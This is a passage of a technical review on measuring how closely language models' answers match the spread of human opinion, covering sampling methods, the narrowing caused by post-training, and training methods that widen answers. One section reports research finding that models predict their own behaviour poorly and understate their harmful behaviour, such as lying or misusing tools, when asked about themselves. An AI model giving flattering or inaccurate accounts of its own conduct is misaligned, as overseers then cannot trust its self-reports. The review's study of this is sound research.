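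Pooling individual answers can also work on disputed labels. Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, had models predict the label each annotator would give, with example labels in the prompt, and combined the predictions. The resulting label shares were competitive in a shared task on disagreement. The method needs data on real annotators, which a researcher starting a new study may not have.

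### Reasoning and reasoning training

Ni and colleagues also tested models from the DeepSeek-R1 series, which were trained by reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answer. They compared these models with ordinary instruction-tuned models built on the same base models. When stating percentages, the reasoning-trained models did better in only 18 percent of 50 comparisons on disputed texts, but in 62 percent of comparisons on random texts.

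Asking the ordinary models to reason step by step improved their percentages in about 70 percent of comparisons, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem. On the disputed chatbot replies, for example, the ordinary models' average TV fell from 0.27 to 0.20, while the reasoning-trained models scored 0.24. Forcing the reasoning-trained models to think longer brought little reliable improvement.

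To find out why, the researchers read the reasoning for 40 texts on which DeepSeek-R1 and the ordinary model DeepSeek-V3 gave different predictions. In 85 percent of cases, R1 assumed that all annotators would apply the guidelines in the same way, while V3 considered their different backgrounds. Ni and colleagues suspect that training on problems with one correct answer causes this. The benefit of step-by-step reasoning may be limited to labelling, because Hu and colleagues found that it lowered GPT-4.1's score on SIMBENCH from 34.6 to 33.1.

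### Moral choices across different question forms

Scherrer, Shi and colleagues (2023) used repeated sampling in an early study of moral choices, *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs*. They gave 28 models 687 scenarios with a clearly preferable action and 680 without one. In one of the ambiguous scenarios, a terminally ill mother in constant pain asks for help to end her life, and the model must choose whether to assist or refuse.

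They asked about each scenario in six forms, made from three question templates with the two actions in either order. They sampled $M$ replies to each form at temperature 1 and sorted the replies by the action they favoured. The model's share for action $a$ is the average over all forms:

$$\hat p(a)=\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z\in Z}\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\mathbf{1}[g(s_{z,m})=a]$$

Here $Z$ is the set of question forms, $s_{z,m}$ is the $m$th reply to form $z$, and $g$ maps a reply to an action.

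As with shuffled survey options, an even average can hide a strong preference for whichever action comes first. Scherrer and colleagues therefore also measured *question-form consistency*, which is 1 minus the average KL divergence of the answer distribution for each question form from the average distribution across forms. With divergence measured in bits, a model that is evenly split on every form scores 1. A model that assists the mother in 90 percent of replies when that action comes first and in 10 percent when it comes second scores 0.47.

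Most models were uncertain in the ambiguous scenarios, but some had clear preferences. GPT-4, two early Claude models and Google's PaLM 2 agreed with each other especially strongly. The study had no data on how people divided over the same scenarios, so it can't show whether the models were more or less divided than people.

The moral framing of a prompt can also change the shares considerably. In a trolley dilemma involving five lobsters, models in *Pull or Not to Pull?* (2025) chose to intervene 41 percent of the time with a plain prompt, 56 percent when the prompt stressed altruism and 29 percent when it stressed utilitarianism.

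### Human judgments of everyday dilemmas

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared models with people on 1,618 dilemmas from Reddit's r/AmITheAsshole, a forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. The human judgments came from 51,776 comments, an average of 32 per dilemma. For each dilemma, the researchers asked each model for a verdict of acceptable or unacceptable as many times as there were human judgments. They then measured the absolute difference between the model's share of "acceptable" verdicts and the human share, which for two options equals the total variation distance (TV).

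In one dilemma, a 16-year-old cashier doesn't know a rule about keeping receipts, and her sister, who is also her supervisor, writes her up without the required warnings. Suppose, using invented counts, that 18 of 32 people find the conduct acceptable and the model answers "acceptable" 29 times out of 32. The shares are 56 and 91 percent, a distance of 0.34. GPT models averaged this distance on the most divided dilemmas, where models often gave a single verdict, usually "acceptable".

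Across all dilemmas, the average distance was 0.25 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.23 for o1 and 0.33 for Claude 3.5 Haiku. A panel that drew each answer from a randomly chosen model did best, at 0.22. Personas based on the commenters' age and gender didn't improve on the GPT models.

These scores are worse than they look. The dilemmas are spread almost uniformly between an even split and full agreement, so the majority's share averages about 75 percent. Guessing 50/50 on every dilemma would therefore score about 0.25, as would always giving the majority's verdict. Drawing 32 answers from the exact human shares would score about 0.06, so random error is not the main problem.

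Temperature mattered more here than it did for the offensive texts. At temperature 0, GPT-4o-mini's distance was 0.34 instead of 0.25, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's was 0.41 instead of 0.29. This makes sense because more of these questions divide people, so giving the same answer every time increases the distance more.

Some of the distance may arise because the models judged short retellings, while people had judged the original posts. To keep models from recognizing the posts, Russo and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite them and kept only the 7.2 percent that it never identified as coming from the forum. In the cashier's story, it is unclear whether the "main actor" is the cashier or her sister.

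Russo and colleagues propose giving the model a different set of moral values in each call, drawn from the values people mention when discussing similar topics. They report that this cut the average distance from 0.22 to 0.08, and from 0.31 to 0.05 on the most divided dilemmas. The 0.05 is hard to explain, because even 32 independent draws from the exact human shares would be off by about 0.07 on such dilemmas. The values also came from comments on the same dilemmas, so the method needs a test on new ones.

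### The missing comparison on moral dilemmas

Recent studies of moral judgment mostly use one method to measure each model's opinions. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) uses token probabilities because repeating a prompt with fixed settings returns the same values, except with GPT-3.5, whose values changed. *Rule vs.Consequence* (2026) also uses token probabilities and finds that "acceptable" had a probability below 10 percent in 59 percent of its examples.

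*Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) compares models on 78 dilemmas, counting 20 sampled answers from Claude Sonnet 4.5 but using token probabilities for the others. Twenty samples can easily miss a rare answer, so Claude could look more certain than the other models only because of the method.

Evidence from neighbouring tasks suggests that stated percentages would do better than sampling on divided dilemmas, and that sampling would do only slightly worse, or even better, where people nearly agree. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* found that GPT-4o failed to sample even from a distribution stated in the prompt, and there is no obvious reason why a moral question would make sampling easier. The problem persists in newer models. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on tasks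 such as economic games and personality questionnaires. General-purpose models' predictions for individuals, once pooled, tended to understate how much people differ.

Stated percentages may be less accurate for moral choices than for polls. SIMBENCH includes 515 cases from the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare. The best models' stated percentages did worse on these cases than on ordinary opinion questions.

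Some human data for a direct test already exists. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) surveyed 132 people on 20 scenarios, but each person saw only one of four versions, so there are about 33 answers per version. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) has human choice rates for 19 dilemmas but uses them only as background. Russo and colleagues' dataset is much larger. For each of its dilemmas, a researcher could ask one model for 32 separate verdicts, then ask it once what percentage of the forum's commenters found the conduct acceptable.

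## How post-training narrows a model's answers, and training that widens them

Base models usually spread their answers more widely than the instruction-tuned models made from them. Researchers have traced much of the difference to post-training, and several groups have since trained models to answer in the right proportions. These methods work well on the tasks the groups tried, but some make the model worse at other tasks.

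### Why rewarding the best answer favours repetition

In reinforcement learning, each reply gets a score, and training changes the model so that its average score rises. If the model gives answer $x$ with probability $\pi(x)$ and that answer earns the reward $r(x)$, the average is

$$\sum_x \pi(x)\,r(x)$$

Suppose the reward for each answer to the income question is the share of raters who agree with it, which is 0.4 for A and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the other answers. As with predictions about individuals, the best strategy is to always answer A. This gives an average reward of 0.40, compared with 0.30 for drawing answers in proportion to those shares.

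Training usually also penalizes the model for moving away from its starting probabilities $\pi_0$. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best distribution is

$$\pi(x)\propto\pi_0(x)\,e^{r(x)/\beta}$$

If the base model starts at 40/30/20/10 and $\beta$ is 0.05, this gives about 90/9/1/0. A led B by 10 points among the raters and now leads by 81 points in the model's answers. This narrowing doesn't depend on the raters' preference for typical text, which would narrow the answers further.

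The same reward does much less harm when the prompt asks for percentages, because the best reply is then one set of numbers, such as 40/30/20/10. A model that gives this reply every time still describes a divided public. Training can therefore make a model repeat itself in both tasks but misrepresent the distribution only when it picks a single option.

Results for Llama 3.1 8B in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* fit this explanation. The prompts stated five target distributions. With one answer per call, the average total variation distance from the targets was 0.19 for the base model and 0.34 for the tuned model. With lists of 20 answers, the averages were 0.08 and 0.06. The base model could already write accurate lists, and tuning preserved that ability.

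### Base models compared with their tuned versions

The same study compared base and tuned models from two more families. The five target distributions were an equal split among five numbers, a fair coin, a 70/30 split, and two uneven splits among five options. Each model gave 200 separate answers per target. Tuning raised the average TV from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral 7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5 7B. A second run with a different random seed ranked the models in the same order.

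On the 70/30 target, however, the tuned Llama model did better than its base model, with a TV of 0.02 compared with 0.15. The base models also sampled poorly. Their average TVs were well above the roughly 0.04 expected of a perfect sampler, and all three had a TV above 0.20 on both uneven five-option targets.

Mistral's developers say they tuned it without reinforcement learning from human feedback, using supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example replies. Training on rewards therefore can't be the only cause of the narrowing. Example replies may also narrow a model's answers if they consistently favour one kind of answer, but the comparison doesn't test this.

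Gu and colleagues found a similar difference without drawing any samples. They asked models for a random digit from 0 to 9, with reasoning turned off, and read the probabilities of the first token. The tuned Qwen3-8B put 97 percent of the probability on two digits, while its base model gave every digit between 5 and 14 percent. The total variation distance from equal shares, calculated from the probabilities they list, was 0.77 for the tuned model and 0.12 for the base model. For OLMo3-7B, it was 0.65 for the tuned model and 0.11 for the base model.

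OLMo-2 7B's developers released the model after each stage of post-training, so comparing the versions shows where the error grows. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* measured all four versions on the same five targets.

| Version of OLMo-2 7B | Average TV | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 | – |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 | 0.085 |
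| After direct preference optimization | 0.411 | 0.090 |
| After reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 0.442 | 0.031 |

Direct preference optimization trains on pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, a program checks whether the model's answers are correct, which is possible for tasks like maths problems. Each stage starts from the previous one, so the table can't show what any stage would do on its own. Reinforcement learning might have added more than 0.031 if the earlier stages hadn't already narrowed the answers.

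A control experiment suggests that more training alone doesn't have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder starts from the same base model as the tuned Qwen2.5 but is trained on trillions more tokens that are not instructions. Its average TV was 0.168, slightly better than the base model's 0.203 and far better than the tuned model's 0.540.

### Scaling the tuning update up and down

A more direct test changes how much of the tuning a model receives. A model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. The researchers subtracted the base model's weights from the tuned model's, multiplied the difference by a factor $\alpha$, and added the result to the base weights:

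$$\theta=\theta_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{tuned}}-\theta_{\text{base}})$$

Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the base model, and $\alpha=1$ gives the tuned one. Setting $\alpha=1.25$ moves a quarter further from the base model than the developers' tuning did. The table gives the average TV and the average probability of the model's top answer.

| $\alpha$ | OLMo-2 (supervised stage only): TV | OLMo-2: top answer | Qwen2.5 (all tuning): TV | Qwen2.5: top answer |
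|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.236 | 0.395 | 0.198 | 0.588 |
| 0.25 | 0.234 | 0.404 | 0.248 | 0.609 |
| 0.5 | 0.254 | 0.431 | 0.291 | 0.635 |
| 0.75 | 0.274 | 0.456 | 0.379 | 0.702 |
| 1 | 0.317 | 0.477 | 0.459 | 0.849 |
| 1.25 | 0.410 | 0.550 | 0.519 | 0.947 |

Both errors grow with the size of the update, apart from a small dip for OLMo-2 at 0.25. This is strong evidence that the tuning itself causes the extra error in these two models.

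The experiment also removes a difference in prompts that weakened the earlier comparison. In that comparison, the base models saw three worked examples before each question, while the tuned models got only the question in their usual chat format. When every version saw the same examples, Qwen2.5's gap fell from 0.34 to 0.26, so nearly a quarter of the original gap may have come from the prompts.

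Too much probability on one answer explains only part of the error. A model that matched the five targets exactly would give its top answer an average probability of 0.46. OLMo-2 comes close at $\alpha=1$, with 0.477, yet its TV is higher than the base model's. It must therefore be too one-sided on some targets and too even on others, or favour the wrong options. Too much probability on one answer is a much better explanation for Qwen2.5, whose top answer's probability rises to 0.849.

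All of these models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, because matching base and tuned versions are harder to find at larger sizes. Larger tuned models also sample badly, but without their base versions we can't tell how much of that comes from tuning. The target distributions were given in the prompt, so these tests don't show what tuning does to a model's answers about public opinion.

### Opinion questions before and after tuning

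Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) provide that evidence for three model families in *Spectrum Tuning*. They compared the models' token-probability distributions with human answers. They also trained a third version of each model with their own method, Spectrum Tuning. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence on GlobalOpinionQA and on Meister and colleagues' book ratings.

| Questions | Model | Base | Instruction-tuned | Spectrum-tuned |
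|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlobalOpinionQA | Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| GlobalOpinionQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
| Book ratings | Gemma 3 12B | 0.063 | 0.328 | 0.051 |
| Book ratings | Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.344 | 0.070 |
| Book ratings | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.061 | 0.247 | 0.046 |

The instruction-tuned models' divergence was one and a half to three times the base models' on GlobalOpinionQA and four to five times on the books. Tuned models did worse than their base models in 20 of Sorensen and colleagues' 21 comparisons. In the other, the tuned Llama model predicted draws from an urn of coloured balls better than its base model, although Sorensen and colleagues write that tuned models did worse on every task they tested.

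The base models' scores don't reflect their low option mass. These models put only about half of their probability on valid answers, so a researcher who sampled replies from them would have to discard many.

Another test shows that tuning can distort a model's confidence while hardly changing its accuracy. The models were given some of a person's answers to the World Values Survey and predicted the next one. Gemma's accuracy was 42.1 percent before tuning and 40.4 percent after, but the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy grew from 1.5 to 22.3 percentage points. After Spectrum Tuning, its accuracy was 42.6 percent and the gap was 0.6 points.

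### Training on many valid answers

Spectrum Tuning trains a base model on more than 90 tasks from over 40 sources, including survey answers, personal preferences and random draws. Each training example describes a task and then gives several outputs from the same source, such as one person's answers to a series of questions, in random order. The model learns to predict the outputs but not the description or the questions.

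The model predicts the first output from the description alone, so it does best by spreading its probability over every plausible output. When predicting later outputs, it can also learn from the earlier ones.

Predicting varied answers doesn't favour repetition as a reward does. If people give answer $x$ with frequency $q(x)$, the average training loss, called *cross-entropy*, is

$$-\sum_x q(x)\log\pi(x)$$

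The loss is lowest when $\pi$ equals $q$. On the income question, a model that matches the public's 40/30/20/10 has a loss of 1.85 bits, while the token probabilities 94/4/1/1 have a loss of 3.42 bits. Because of the logarithm, giving a very low probability to an answer that people do choose adds a lot to the loss.

In 21 comparisons with base models, Spectrum Tuning matched the target distribution better in ten, about equally well in ten and worse in one. It also raised the probability on valid answers above 90 percent. Its average JS divergence from the target was 0.069, compared with 0.083 for the base models and 0.228 for the instruction-tuned ones. Most of its advantage over instruction-tuned models therefore comes from avoiding the increase in divergence that instruction tuning causes.

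That harm also seems reversible. When Sorensen and colleagues applied Spectrum Tuning to the instruction-tuned models instead of the base models, the average was again 0.069.

The type of data matters as well as the method. The researchers trained one version of the model on a small amount of their varied data, and another on the same amount of data in the same format, but from tasks with a single correct answer. The average divergence was 0.086 with the varied data and 0.111 with the single-answer tasks.

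Spectrum-tuned models are about as capable as their base models on general tests, so they are usually worse than instruction-tuned ones. They often ignore requests such as "in five words", so they can't simply replace a chat model. The comparison also uses token probabilities, the method that suits instruction-tuned models least, so it doesn't show that a Spectrum-tuned model would do better than an ordinary instruction-tuned model asked to state percentages.

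### A reward for each answer in a group

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model to vary its answers if the reward depends on how often each answer appears. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* suggests rewards for groups of answers but doesn't test them. Arabi and colleagues developed such a reward for *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), a common training method.

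In GRPO, the model gives a group of $G$ replies to one prompt, and each reply gets a reward. The method subtracts the group's average reward from each one. Training then makes replies with a positive result more likely and replies with a negative result less likely:

$$\tilde A_i=r_i-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}r_j$$

For a maths problem, the reward can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. No single answer to the income question is wrong, because the model should give A, B, C and D in the right proportions.

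Scoring the whole group by its distance from the target teaches the model nothing, however good or bad the group is. Suppose the target is 40/30/20/10 and ten replies contain seven As, two Bs, one C and no D. The group's TV is 0.30, so every reply gets a reward of −0.30. The average reward is also −0.30, and subtracting it leaves zero for every reply.

Arabi and colleagues tried to fix this by splitting 256 replies into four subgroups of 64 and comparing the subgroups' scores. This gives nonzero rewards, but every A and B reply in a subgroup still gets the same reward, even if A is too common and B too rare. On most training targets, the median TV started and ended at 0.55.

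Their solution gives each answer its own reward. Let $q(x)$ be the target share of answer $x$ (in the distance formulas earlier, $q$ was the model's share) and $\pi(x)$ the model's probability of giving it. The squared distance between the two is

$$D=\sum_x\left(\pi(x)-q(x)\right)^2$$

If $\pi(x)$ rises slightly, $D$ changes at the rate $2(\pi(x)-q(x))$. To reduce $D$, the reward should be the negative of this rate, $2(q(x)-\pi(x))$, which is positive for answers the model gives too rarely and negative for those it gives too often.

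The true $\pi(x)$ is usually unknown, so Arabi and colleagues estimate it from the other replies in the group. If reply $i$ gives answer $x_i$, its reward is

$$A_i=2\left(q(x_i)-\hat p_{-i}(x_i)\right)$$

where $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is the *leave-one-out frequency*, the share of the other $G-1$ replies that give the same answer. They call this reward the *witness advantage*, after the statistical name for a function that shows where two distributions differ.

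For the group of ten replies, the calculation is:

| Answer | Replies | Target share | Share of the other nine | Reward | After subtracting the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7 | 0.40 | 6/9 | −0.53 | −0.28 |
| B | 2 | 0.30 | 1/9 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| C | 1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.66 |
| D | 0 | 0.10 | – | – | – |

Training on this group makes A less likely and B and C more likely. D gets no reward because it never appeared, but it can still gain some of the probability that A loses.

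Each reply's frequency is computed from the other $G-1$ replies in its group, because including the reply itself would make training penalize common answers too weakly. The frequency would become $1/G$ plus $(G-1)/G$ times the leave-one-out frequency. The added $1/G$ is the same for every reply and has no effect on average, but the factor $(G-1)/G$ makes the model's share look slightly too small. Subtracting the group's average creates a second, equally large bias towards concentrated answers, which the leave-one-out count doesn't remove. With 64 replies, this second bias shifts the best solution by a total variation distance of at most 0.016.

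The size of the reward matters too. When training used only the reward's sign, the median TV on targets with many rare outcomes ended at 0.60, compared with 0.10 for the full reward. On the other targets, the two did about equally well. Rare outcomes are a problem because, in a group of 64 replies, an answer that appears in just one of the other 63 already has a share of 1.6 percent. If an answer's target is below that, the sign depends only on whether any other reply gave the answer, not on how rare it should be. An answer with a target of 0.1 percent would therefore keep gaining probability until it reached about 1.1 percent.

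The formula also implies that a model must sometimes give a different answer before this reward can train it to do so more often. If all ten replies are A, each gets a reward of $2(0.4-1)=-1.2$, and subtracting the average leaves zero. GPT-4o, which answered A in all 200 calls with a 70/30 target, might therefore need another kind of training first.

### How well the witness advantage works

Arabi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small tuned model, on 80 targets from five families of mathematical distributions for about one hour on one graphics processor. They measured excess TV, which is the total variation distance between the model's answers and the target, minus the distance expected of a perfect sampler. Outside the family with many rare outcomes, training reduced the median excess TV from 0.477 to 0.101 on the training targets and from 0.483 to 0.161 on targets from the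 same families with new parameters.

The next table gives results for 100 targets from five new families. MMLU tests academic knowledge and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions.

| Method | MMLU, percent | IFEval, percent | Median excess TV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witness advantage | 58.3 | 52.8 | 0.376 |
| Supervised training on target probabilities | 48.2 | 28.1 | 0.406 |
| No training, best temperature for each target | 58.4 | 51.2 | 0.478 |
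| No training, Verbalized Sampling | 58.4 | 51.2 | 0.518 |
| No training, plain request | 58.4 | 51.2 | 0.589 |

The main alternative to the witness advantage is supervised training, which minimizes cross-entropy to the target. It fitted the training targets better and did better on new parameters of familiar families, with an excess TV of 0.094. But it lowered the model's score by 10 points on MMLU and 23 on IFEval, while the witness advantage hardly changed either score. The witness advantage still did poorly on new families, where it removed only 36 percent of the error.

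The results were much better on tasks with at most six answer options. Arabi and colleagues trained the model on draws from urns of coloured balls and on answers from GlobalOpinionQA. The prompts stated the share of each colour or answer and asked for one draw. Training removed 80 to 92 percent of the excess TV on test prompts for these tasks, and 61 to 72 percent on the book ratings, a task the model hadn't seen in training. After training, this small model was closer to the stated distributions than a Llama model with 8 billion parameters that hadn't had this training. Its MMLU score fell by 2.1 points, more than random variation would explain.

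These prompts supply the public's answers, so a model can succeed without knowing anything about public opinion. A harder version left out the shares, so the model had to work them out from the balls in the urn or infer them from the respondent's country. Training removed 56 to 69 percent of the excess total variation distance (TV) in this version.

This is encouraging for opinion simulations, but it doesn't show that the model has learned how countries differ. It could instead have learned from GlobalOpinionQA how survey answers usually divide. Just spreading its answers more evenly would improve its results on many of these questions. Comparing its errors across countries with the errors from using a single average distribution for every country would help separate the two explanations.

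### A model whose lists were as wrong as its draws

The untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model is also an exception to the rule that models state distributions well. In five of six families, it correctly named the type of distribution and the parameters for 90 to 100 percent of the targets. But when Arabi and colleagues used Verbalized Sampling, which asks for several outcomes with probabilities, the model's lists had a median total variation distance of 0.71, about as far from the targets as its separate draws.

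Naming a distribution is easier than stating how often each outcome occurs. A model may correctly identify that the number of calls follows a Poisson distribution with an average of four, but be unable to calculate how often there will be exactly six. Similarly, it could correctly report that most people favour reducing income differences, but be unable to determine whether 40 or 60 percent want the government to do "a great deal".

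GPT-4o's percentages were almost exact when the prompt stated the target distribution, and models with 7 or 8 billion parameters still described the distribution of survey answers more accurately than their samples reproduced it. The failure may therefore be limited to very small models or to distributions with many outcomes. Researchers should still test a model's stated percentages before using them to correct its samples.

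### Fine-tuning on random numbers

The large losses from supervised training in Arabi and colleagues' experiment may not be typical. Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, tested two supervised methods on 12 models with 0.6 to 27 billion parameters. They trained the models to give one random number at a time from 24 families of distributions, then tested them on 12 other families. They trained a small set of additional weights instead of changing all the existing ones.

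In the *hard-target* method, a program draws numbers from the right distribution and the model learns to predict them. The *soft-target* method gives the model the correct probability of every possible next token. For token $v$ after the text $s$, this is

$$q(v\mid s)=\frac{\text{total share of answers that begin with } s \text{ and then } v}{\text{total share of answers that begin with } s}$$

Suppose the answers 10, 12 and 20 should appear 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time, and each digit is one token. The first digit should be 1 with probability 0.8. After a 1, the next digit should be 0 with probability $0.5/0.8$, or 0.625, and 2 with probability 0.375. The soft-target method trains the model on these probabilities directly, while the hard-target method needs many draws to convey them. The hard-target method used about ten times as many training steps.

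Both methods typically reduced the Wasserstein distance from the target to between a quarter and a half of its original value, including on new families. Changing the temperature instead of fine-tuning gave better results for only the smallest of the 12 models, even when the best temperature for each prompt was chosen after seeing the results.

The training also changed answers to requests that mentioned no distribution, such as naming a random city. Distinct answers made up 11 percent of Qwen3-14B's replies before training and 49 percent after soft-target training. Eight of the 12 models gave more varied answers with both methods. GPT-OSS-20B's share of distinct answers doubled, but its score on a benchmark that rewards both variety and usefulness fell from 3.8 to 2.2.

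Each method lowered the average score on general tests for nine of the 12 models, in some cases only slightly, and raised it for the other three. Arithmetic reasoning declined most clearly. Baldelli and colleagues suggest that training on short answers without reasoning may discourage the longer reasoning that maths problems need. Their tests and models differ from those of Arabi and colleagues, so the results don't show which approach reduces general performance less for the same improvement in sampling.

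Baldelli and colleagues recommend an ordinary random number generator when the distribution is already written down, because it is exact and takes less computation. Their training is meant for requests where the distribution is only implied and nobody can list all the valid answers. Survey questions fall between these cases, because the options are known but the share of people choosing each one usually isn't. Training a model to draw random numbers may help it sample from shares it has already learned, but can't provide information about what people think.

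## What each method says about the model itself

Suppose a model states that the public divides 35/30/20/15 on the income question, but answers A in 94 of 100 calls when asked for its own view. The percentages may be an accurate belief about people, yet someone who asks the model the question will nearly always get "a great deal". Whether the percentages or the answers represent the model's opinion is a question of *validity*, meaning whether a measurement captures what the researcher claims it does. A low TV doesn't establish validity, because TV only compares the model's shares with people's.

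### The case for each reading

The main argument for stated percentages is that they can express much more of what the model has learned than a single letter can. But when the prompt asks about the public, the percentages are the model's belief about the public, and they need not match the answers it gives when it is asked the question itself. In the same way, a political scientist may know that 40 percent of voters want the government to do a great deal and still vote against that every time.

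A researcher could instead ask the model about itself, for example how often it would answer A. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, give good reason to doubt such reports. They measured models' behaviour in nine evaluations, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects, and had the models predict those rates. When the models saw only a description of the situation, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.04 with the measured rates. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. The correlation was slightly higher (0.28) when the models answered the same question about "capable AI agents in general", and higher still (0.35) when each model's rates were compared with what other models predicted about themselves.

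The models also understated harmful behaviour more when the question was about themselves. These results may not fully apply to survey opinions, because questions about opinions may invite less self-flattery than questions about lying or misusing tools. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) cites similar problems with personality questionnaires, where answers shift with small changes in wording and self-reported traits correlate weakly with behaviour.

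Token probabilities describe the model more directly, since the software draws every reply from them. *Production and Perception in LLMs* (2026) prefers them for this reason. It cites Hu and Levy (2023), who found that models' answers to questions about language diverged from the probabilities those models gave to the language itself. The divergence grew as the prompt moved further from plain next-word prediction. In sampling tests by Arabi and colleagues, a small Qwen model put 67.8 percent of its probability on heads for a coin that should land heads 0.5 percent of the time. The error was already in the probabilities before any sampling, and the model's description of the coin wouldn't have revealed it.

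A weakness of token probabilities is that few people ask a model for a single letter. The probabilities describe one position in the text, after one prompt, with the options in one order, and the model's written reply may differ.

Repeated sampling comes closest to what users receive, because it counts finished answers, including refusals. It also shows how little a model's answers can vary. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, GPT-4o gave the same answer in all 50 calls for 57 of 100 combinations of persona and question. But a count doesn't show how firmly the model holds to an answer. With a single fixed prompt, a model that might switch from A to B as soon as the user asks for a different point of view would score 100 percent for A, the same as a model that would repeat A whatever the user says.

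If a model's opinion means the answer it tends to give, sampling it repeatedly and counting its replies gives the most direct evidence. Token probabilities are an approximation that takes less compute but is sometimes wrong. The percentages a model states about the public are evidence of how it thinks the public would answer.

### When the top answers differ

*Speak vs. Know*, by the same three researchers as Liu and colleagues' study of countries, measures how much a model's stated percentages differ from its token probabilities. It calls the stated percentages the *knowledge distribution* and the token probabilities the *behavior distribution*. Three models answered World Values Survey questions as a typical respondent from each of 66 countries and regions, and also stated what percentage of people in each place would choose each answer. The two distributions had different top answers on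 37 percent of the questions.

| Model | Same top answer | Alignment: tokens | Alignment: stated | Soft accuracy: tokens | Soft accuracy: stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 64.9% | 0.765 | 0.875 | 0.799 | 0.809 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 62.5% | 0.804 | 0.865 | 0.813 | 0.791 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 60.5% | 0.779 | 0.843 | 0.748 | 0.765 |

Soft accuracy is about the same for both readings, so when they disagree about the most popular answer, the percentages don't seem to be right much more often. The name "knowledge distribution" therefore overstates what the percentages show.

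The difference in spread on the World Values Survey also appeared in a second test of six models on the three datasets that Meister and colleagues used. Average normalized entropy was 0.75 for people, 0.85 for stated percentages and 0.32 for token probabilities, so the stated percentages were less than a quarter as far from the human figure as the token probabilities were.

Some of the disagreements in the 37 percent may not be real contradictions. Stated percentages are often so close together that a point or two decides the top answer, and the study counts a disagreement the same way whether that answer leads by one point or 30. The word "typical" in the prompt is also ambiguous, since it could refer to the most popular answer or to the middle respondent's answer. On the income question, the most popular answer is A, but the middle respondent, with people ordered from "a great deal" to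 "nothing at all", chose B. A model could therefore answer B as a typical respondent and still give A the highest percentage without contradicting itself.

The study's measure of "behavior" is also narrow, because the prompt demanded an answer of exactly one character. According to the study, token probabilities determine a deployed model's output because the software takes the most probable token. That is true for this prompt at temperature 0, but ordinary users mostly get longer replies, often at higher temperatures. The 37 percent figure is a good reason to check both readings, but it doesn't measure how often a model's statements contradict what it does in use.

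### Why Mongolia ranked second

*Speak vs. Know* ranked the 66 countries and regions by alignment with OLMo's stated percentages. Mongolia came second, just behind the United States, although OLMo's training data contained almost no Mongolian text. Liu and colleagues had already found surprisingly high scores for Mongolia and Slovakia with DeepSeek-R1, and suggested that the model might have learned about these countries indirectly, from regional media or texts in other languages.

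The newer study gives a simpler explanation, that two nearly even distributions get a high alignment score because they resemble each other. Comparing the scores with those of a distribution that gives each answer an equal share shows this.

| Alignment score | United States | Mongolia | Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo's stated percentages | 0.892 | 0.888 | 0.767 |
| Equal shares for every option | 0.800 | 0.863 | 0.750 |
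| Difference | 0.092 | 0.025 | 0.017 |

OLMo improves on equal shares by 0.092 for the United States but by only 0.025 for Mongolia, close to its result for Myanmar, which is at the bottom of the ranking.

The prompts behind this ranking also named no country. OLMo gave one set of percentages per question, and the researchers compared that set with all 66 places. The amount of Mongolian text the model had read therefore has little bearing on Mongolia's score. A high score could show only that Mongolian opinion resembles the model's default percentages, not that the model had learned anything about Mongolia in particular.

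### Mixing the two readings

*Speak vs. Know* proposes a *balanced distribution* that keeps the spread of the stated percentages but puts the token probabilities' top answer first:

$$D=w\,D_{\text{token}}+(1-w)\,D_{\text{stated}}$$

The weight $w$ lies between 0 and 1. To see what it does, suppose the model in the income example had stated 33/37/18/12 when the public's actual distribution was 40/30/20/10. Its TV would be only 0.09, an excellent score. But it would have given B the highest percentage, even though it answers B only 4 percent of the time.

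In the mixture, A has $33+61w$ percent and B has $37-33w$ percent. A overtakes B when $94w>4$, so any weight $w$ above about 0.043 makes A, the model's own top answer, the top answer in the mixture too.

| Token weight $w$ | A | B | C | D | TV from the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (stated percentages) | 33 | 37 | 18 | 12 | 0.09 |
| 0.05 | 36 | 35 | 17 | 11 | 0.07 |
| 0.40 | 57 | 24 | 11 | 8 | 0.17 |
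| 1 (token probabilities) | 94 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 0.54 |

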